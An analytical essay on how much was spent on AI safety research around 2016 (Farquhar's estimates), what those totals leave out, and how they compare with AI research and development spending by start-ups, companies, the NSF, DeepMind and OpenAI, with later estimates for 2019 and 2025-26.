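Farquhar excluded work done for reasons unconnected with AI safety, which probably affects the total far more than any duplicate does. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) mentions two American public programmes that a wider definition might include. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a programme on explainable AI, which aims to let people understand why a system reached its conclusion. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had called for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves.

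Open Philanthropy gave no budget for either. But Farquhar's total is so small that a single programme spending $6.56m a year would double it. If a programme spent $20m a year and an estimator judged a third of that relevant, it would add $6.7m. (The $20m is only an illustration, not an estimate of what DARPA or the NSF spent.)

University research on robustness, or how well a system handles situations unlike those it trained on, is even harder to add up. Rejected applications to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) give some idea of how much research academics were willing to describe as relevant. Applicants asked for $105m in total, according to FLI, and roughly $98m of that went unfunded, or about $33m a year over three years. If a tenth of the rejected work went ahead with other money, it would add $3.3m a year, half of Farquhar's 2016 total. The tenth is a guess, and academics may also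 have changed their plans to suit FLI's call for proposals.

Universities probably paid part of the cost of the successful projects too. Many of these projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, which surprised Open Philanthropy because it expected a single graduate student to cost more. FLI had limited overheads to 15% and told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, so applicants may have requested less than their projects really cost. If 20 projects actually cost $100,000 a year each, the extra $40,000 per project would add $0.8m a year.

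Spending estimates also leave out unpaid time. FLI's directors ran the organisation without pay, and one of its volunteers, Richard Mallah, went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops in 2015 while working full time for a company. In 2016 one volunteer coordinator oversaw more than 300 hours of other people's work, about a sixth of a full-time year. At a salary of $100,000, those hours would be worth perhaps $17,000, though some went into translating web pages and building an app about nuclear weapons.

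Carrick Flynn of FHI and Allan Dafoe of Yale set up a new research group on the global politics of AI, which had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Farquhar entered $0.02m for it in 2016. If thirty volunteers each gave five hours a week for 48 weeks, they would work 7,200 hours, or about four full-time jobs. At $100,000 per job, their work would be worth $0.4m in a full year.

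The possible additions to one year's total look like this:

| Left out | Possible addition ($m) | Main assumption |
|---|---:|---|
| FLI's own outreach and conferences | 0.26 | All of it concerned AI |
| University costs not covered by FLI grants | 0.80 | 20 projects cost $100,000 a year each |
| Volunteers | 0.42 | Five hours a week for the politics group |
| FLI's rejected proposals | 3.30 | A tenth went ahead with other money |
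| One public programme | 6.70 | It spent $20m, a third of it relevant |
| Sum | 11.48 | |

Adding all of it to Farquhar's 2016 figure gives $18.0m, nearly three times his total. This would lower AI safety's neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about 0.9 points. But nearly 90% of the added money comes from the last two items, which rest on the weakest assumptions.

### Whether the wider work should count

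The main argument for including mainstream research is that its results don't depend on why someone paid for it. Brian Ziebart's FLI-funded team published work on making statistical predictions reliable when the training data are unrepresentative, a problem that many researchers with no interest in existential risk also study. A donor who wants to know how much of the problem other people will solve anyway has reason to care about all of this work.

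The safety community may also have helped bring in some of the public money. An NSF programme director contacted Stuart Russell partly because of an open letter from FLI, and Russell argued for including language like FLI's in the NSF call. Open Philanthropy thought the DARPA programme might have some connection to the attention around FLI's grants, but it had no specific evidence.

It is very hard to tell which mainstream work is relevant to AI safety. Open Philanthropy helped choose FLI's projects but still had low confidence in its judgements of them. It thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It had also become more worried about researchers who describe their proposals as AI safety and then do the work they would have done anyway. If that happens when a funder asks specifically for safety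 research, it would be a much bigger problem in a count of ordinary computer science grants.

80,000 Hours counts only direct effort on each problem, so adding neighbouring research for AI alone would make AI look less neglected than problems such as pandemics, where ordinary medical research also helps. An estimator could include indirect work for every problem, but would have to guess how much of it is relevant to each. Unpaid time belongs in a measure of effort but not in a measure of money, and anyone who includes it should do so for every group, not only those that mention their volunteers.

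The narrow count seems right for Farquhar's purpose, because a wide definition would have almost completely hidden how the community was changing. Adding a constant $50m a year of neighbouring research would have raised the total by only 9%, from $51.75m in 2014 to $56.56m in 2016, while the community's own spending nearly quadrupled.

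## How the totals compared with spending on AI research and development

Advocates often compare the small amount spent on AI safety with the huge amount spent on AI, but the safety figure is the more certain of the two. Most plausible corrections leave Farquhar's narrow total for 2016 between $6m and $9m, while possible figures for AI spending that year range from $11m at a single laboratory to $39bn across whole industries. The comparison therefore depends far more on which figure for AI spending is used than on any error in the safety estimate.

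Ideally, the denominator would be total spending on AI research and development by companies, universities and governments in 2016. Nobody measured that, so people used other figures that were available.

### Money raised by start-ups

The most convenient figure is $5bn, the value of equity deals (sales of shares to investors) with AI start-ups. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) came out on 20 February 2017, the same day as Farquhar's guest post for AI Impacts, so anyone could divide one number by the other:

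$$\frac{\$6.56\text{m}}{\$5{,}000\text{m}} \approx 0.13\%$$

That is one dollar in 760. AI Impacts took the $5bn figure from a market-research firm and had not checked whether the data were complete or trustworthy.

CB Insights (2017) counted 658 deals with over 550 start-ups that used AI as a core part of their products. Some developed AI techniques, while others applied them to advertising, health care or searching a wine database by picture. The largest deal was Volkswagen's $300m investment in Gett, a ride-hailing company that used AI to help dispatch cars. This deal was 46 times Farquhar's total for the AI safety field, but much of the money presumably went to running and expanding a taxi business.

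The $5bn also leaves out a lot of research, including university research, start-ups that mainly built robots, and what Google and other large companies spent on their own teams.

Timing also affects the comparison, because CB Insights counted money in the year start-ups raised it, much like counting grants in the year they were awarded. Investment grew by about 60% in 2016 and by roughly 50% a year over the longer period. If start-ups spent each year's money evenly over three years, they spent about $3.4bn in 2016, and the ratio rises to 0.19%. Using award years for grants and fundraising years for start-ups gives a similar ratio, since the $11m of AI grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2016 is 0.22% of the $5bn start-ups raised.

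### Private investment in later data

By 2019 the published figures for private investment were much larger and varied widely. VentureBeat's *AI startup funding hit new high of $26.6 billion in 2019* gives the CB Insights total in its title, but also cites a figure of more than $70 billion from the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, found that investment had risen that year, while its competitor PitchBook recorded fewer and smaller deals than in 2018.

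| 2019 AI safety total | Share of $26.6bn | Share of $70bn |
|---|---:|---:|
| $15.1m, from recipients' budgets | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| $40m, from donors' giving | 0.15% | 0.06% |

On the CB Insights figures, the ratio either halved from 0.13% in 2016 or rose slightly. The first row probably exaggerates the fall because it leaves out company safety teams, which Farquhar's total includes.

Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) uses data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The data start in 2016 and cover venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions. They exclude companies' internal research spending and all investment in publicly traded companies. About 40% of deals have no disclosed amount, so CSET estimates those amounts from comparable deals.

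An earlier edition, Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024), warned that a large acquisition can distort a single year. In 2014, for example, Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400m, while DeepMind (2016) reported expenses of £38.2m for that year. A series that includes acquisitions would count more than ten times what DeepMind spent, although the money went to DeepMind's owners, not its research budget. In later years the series would omit almost all of DeepMind's spending, because the money came from Google.

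Both editions also adjust amounts for inflation to 2021 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 13% between 2016 and 2021, so Farquhar's $6.56m becomes roughly $7.4m in 2021 dollars. Dividing the original figure by the adjusted series gives a ratio about 11% too low.

### What companies spent on AI themselves

McKinsey Global Institute's *How artificial intelligence can deliver real value to companies* gives a much bigger total for 2016, between $26bn and $39bn, about three times as much as in 2013. Most of it was internal spending by large technology companies such as Amazon, Baidu and Google. AI safety spending was between 0.017% and 0.025% of that total.

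This denominator at least includes the companies that did much of the world's AI research, but it is unclear how much of the money was spent on research. The web summary describes most of it as internal R&D, whereas the discussion paper it is based on describes the same spending as R&D and deployment. Deployment could include installing AI-powered robots in a warehouse, which is expensive but from which researchers learn little. The total also includes outside investment in AI companies, which has the same problems as the start-up figure, and leaves out government-funded university research.

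If only a tenth of the lower figure had paid for research, the denominator would be $2.6bn and the ratio 0.25%. The tenth is only illustrative, but it shows that separating research from deployment could change the ratio more than anything in Farquhar's data.

### Government research budgets

The best government records come from the United States. According to AI Impacts, the NSF planned to spend $935.8m on computer science in 2016, including $194.9m for its Information and Intelligent Systems division, which funded most of the NSF's AI research. Farquhar's total is 0.7% of the computer science budget and 3.4% of the division's budget.

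Even the division's budget is too broad a measure of AI spending, because only one of its three programmes, Robust Intelligence, was clearly about AI. The other two covered how people interact with computers and how to organise information. AI Impacts quotes an earlier estimate by Muehlhauser and Sinick, who assumed that each programme got a third of the money. On that assumption, Robust Intelligence had about $65m in 2016, and AI safety spending was equal to 10% of that amount.

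The division's budget grew by only 5% between 2014 and 2016, while Farquhar's total nearly quadrupled. So the ratio of AI safety spending to this part of public research funding rose from 0.9% to 3.4%.

But the NSF is one agency in one country, and AI Impacts' figures for other governments are hard to use because they cover such different things that their sum would have no clear meaning. The Pentagon intended to request $12bn to $15bn for AI weapon technology in its 2017 budget, but weapons programmes spend a lot on hardware. South Korea said it would spend about $840m on AI by 2020, or perhaps $170m a year. Japan's ¥26 trillion plan covered science and technology in general, and China's target of about $15bn was for the size of its AI market, not for research spending.

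### The accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI published accounts for their whole operations. DeepMind's expenses were £164m in 2016 and £333.8m in 2017, according to Business Insider India's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* (2018). It reported £568m for 2018 and £717m for 2019. OpenAI's figures come from its tax returns on ProPublica.

| Year | DeepMind (£m) | OpenAI ($m) |
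|---|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 38.2 | – |
| 2015 | 54.2 | – |
| 2016 | 164.0 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 333.8 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 568.0 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 717.0 | 3.3 (non-profit only) |

In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its work into a new company without shrinking overall, and its tax return for that year covers only the original non-profit. Sutskever, for example, received $29,167 from the non-profit and $234,274 from related organisations.

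Not all of DeepMind's spending was on research. DeepMind described its business as both researching and applying machine learning, and some of its staff worked on health care or on services for Google, such as cooling its data centres. It also bought a health company in 2016 for £1.4m and soon wrote off nearly half of that. But the purely non-research items that are easy to identify (write-downs on the health company and on patents, plus legal fees) come to only about £1.7m, or 1% of the year's expenses. Staff were the largest cost, reaching £398m in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019).

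DeepMind's 2019 accounts describe its income from other parts of Google's parent company as payment for research and development. Subtracting the £40m of such income that DeepMind earned in 2016, in order to exclude commercial work, might therefore remove research spending instead.

OpenAI's 2016 figure is closer to pure research spending, since only $0.68m of the $11.2m went on management, according to Siviq. The total slightly understates what OpenAI paid out that year, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. OpenAI bought about $658,000 of equipment and building improvements, but only $92,394 of that counts as a 2016 expense.

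### The 2016 ratios side by side

The next table divides Farquhar's $6.56m by each candidate. It converts DeepMind's pounds at $1.30, the rate that Business Insider India used.

| Denominator | Amount | AI safety spending as a share | One dollar in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| McKinsey, upper figure | $39bn | 0.017% | 5,900 |
| McKinsey, lower figure | $26bn | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| AI start-up deals | $5bn | 0.13% | 760 |
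| NSF computer science | $936m | 0.7% | 140 |
| All of DeepMind | $213m | 3.1% | 32 |
| NSF intelligent systems | $195m | 3.4% | 30 |
| NSF Robust Intelligence (a third of the row above) | $65m | 10% | 10 |
| All of OpenAI | $11.2m | 58% | 1.7 |

The largest denominator is about 3,500 times the smallest. The last few rows are included for scale, not as serious estimates of worldwide AI R&D spending. By Farquhar's count, the whole AI safety field in 2016 spent just over half as much as OpenAI did in its first full year, and about a thirtieth as much as DeepMind.

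Most of these ratios also compare different kinds of work. Farquhar's total includes philosophers in Oxford and a non-profit in Berkeley, none of whom start-up investors or the NSF's AI programme were paying for. Comparing safety work with other AI work of the same type changes the results a lot:

- Technical safety research at universities cost $1.22m in 2016, which is 1.9% of the estimated Robust Intelligence budget rather than 10%. This is still imperfect, because some of the safety grants went to universities outside the United States.
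- Safety research at companies cost $1.6m, which is between 0.004% and 0.006% of McKinsey's total. That is one dollar in 16,000 to 24,000.

The company ratio is low partly because Farquhar found safety researchers at only three companies, while McKinsey's figure covers many large businesses that used AI but did little fundamental research. A comparison within one laboratory avoids this problem.

### Safety research as a share of DeepMind

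Farquhar's estimate of $1.0m for DeepMind's safety team in 2016 is 0.47% of the company's $213m in expenses. The two figures are fairly comparable because both cover the same employer and year, and both are meant to include overheads and computing.

However, DeepMind's total works out at $533,000 for each of its 400 employees, well above Farquhar's $300,000. Correcting for this and for the team's late arrival gives a range:

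| How to count the safety team | Cost ($m) | Share of DeepMind's expenses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Farquhar's figure | 1.00 | 0.47% |
| Three of the team start on 1 November | 0.45 | 0.21% |
| The same dates, at $477,000 per person | 0.72 | 0.34% |
| 3.3 people all year, at $533,000 per person | 1.78 | 0.83% |

The third row is probably the best guess, because it allows for the late arrivals and DeepMind's higher costs. The last row better describes the company at the end of the year, when three or four people out of 400 worked on safety.

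Safety's share of DeepMind's spending doesn't seem to have grown. Farquhar's $0.4m for 2015 is 0.57% of DeepMind's expenses at the same exchange rate, or 0.48% at the stronger 2015 rate of about $1.53. His $1.5m forecast for 2017 is 0.35% of what DeepMind spent that year. The safety team was growing quickly, but so was DeepMind's total spending. To keep the 2016 share of 0.47%, DeepMind would have had to spend about $4.4m on safety in 2019, enough for roughly 15 researchers at $300,000 each. It may well have had that many by then, but its accounts give no separate figure for safety.

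OpenAI devoted a larger share of its money to safety. Farquhar's estimate of $0.45m is 4.0% of its 2016 expenses. That assumes one and a half safety researchers, the top of his range, and half a researcher would make it 1.3%. Across the two laboratories, he counted $1.45m of safety research out of about $224m, or 0.65%. This is five times the ratio based on start-up deals, but it leaves out the many AI companies with no safety team.

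### The ratios that advocates used

80,000 Hours contrasted the millions of dollars going into safety with the billions going into making AI more powerful. The orders of magnitude are right, since McKinsey's range and the start-up deals are both in the billions, and every plausible estimate of total safety spending was in the millions.

The comparison "millions against billions" is also very hard to get wrong, because it covers such a wide range of ratios. It could describe $9m against $1bn, which is about $1 for every $110, or $2m against $40bn, which is $1 for every $20,000, and the difference might matter to a donor.

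The two figures also cover different kinds of spending. The safety figure, in the millions, was for people deliberately working on one problem. The start-up figure, in the billions, included money for ride-hailing and warehouse robots, much of which did nothing to make AI more powerful. But it left out Google's own researchers, who were doing the work that worried 80,000 Hours. The first error overstates spending on making AI more powerful and the second understates it, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

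Critch avoided the problem by comparing safety spending with world GDP, which statisticians do measure. But his ratio has almost nothing to do with AI, since most small research fields would look severely underfunded compared with world GDP.

80,000 Hours' neglectedness score doesn't use any of these ratios, and it would stay the same if the world's AI budget doubled. The ratios matter if safety researchers need to finish their work before other researchers build something dangerous, because more spending on AI could leave them less time. But that depends on how quickly each group makes progress per dollar, which the ratios don't measure.

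### Ordinary research that also makes AI safer

The argument for counting mainstream research as safety spending also applies to these ratios, which treat safety and AI research as separate even though a lot of ordinary AI research makes systems safer. A company that builds self-driving cars, for example, has to keep them from hitting people.

If even 1% of AI investment paid for research that made AI safer, the amount would far exceed Farquhar's narrow total. One per cent of the $5bn raised by start-ups would be $50m, which would raise the safety share from 0.13% to 1.1%. One per cent of McKinsey's lower figure would be $260m, about 40 times Farquhar's total.

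The usual reply is that companies would fund this work anyway. Crashes are bad for business, so Zoox, a self-driving-car company that raised $200m in 2016, did not need philanthropic money to make its cars safe. On this view, people deciding where extra money is needed should look at work that gets funded only if someone cares about the risk.

Work that companies fund anyway can leave less of the problem for donors to solve, depending on which failures companies have reason to fix. They have strong reasons to fix failures that customers notice, but weaker reasons to study failures that might appear only in much more capable systems or would mostly harm other people. Advocates of AI safety worried mainly about the second kind. If they were right that it needs different research, the narrow numerator, which excludes companies' reliability work, is appropriate. But if methods for making today's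 systems reliable also work on more capable ones, the published ratios greatly overstated the imbalance.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The ratio is still uncertain. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* puts the ratio of safety to capabilities spending at 1 to 10,000 or worse, and safety funding at 0.0004% of world GDP, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. With world GDP at roughly $115 trillion, safety funding would be about $460m, and a ratio of 1 to 10,000 would put AI capabilities spending at $4.6 trillion a year, about 4% of world GDP. The $460m is more plausible, since the project counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, who would cost $330m at Farquhar's old rate of $300,000 each. If AI spending is between $300bn and $1 trillion a year, safety gets one dollar in about 650 to 2,200. The 2016 figure of one in 760 falls within that range, even though safety's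 share of world GDP is now more than 30 times what Critch calculated.
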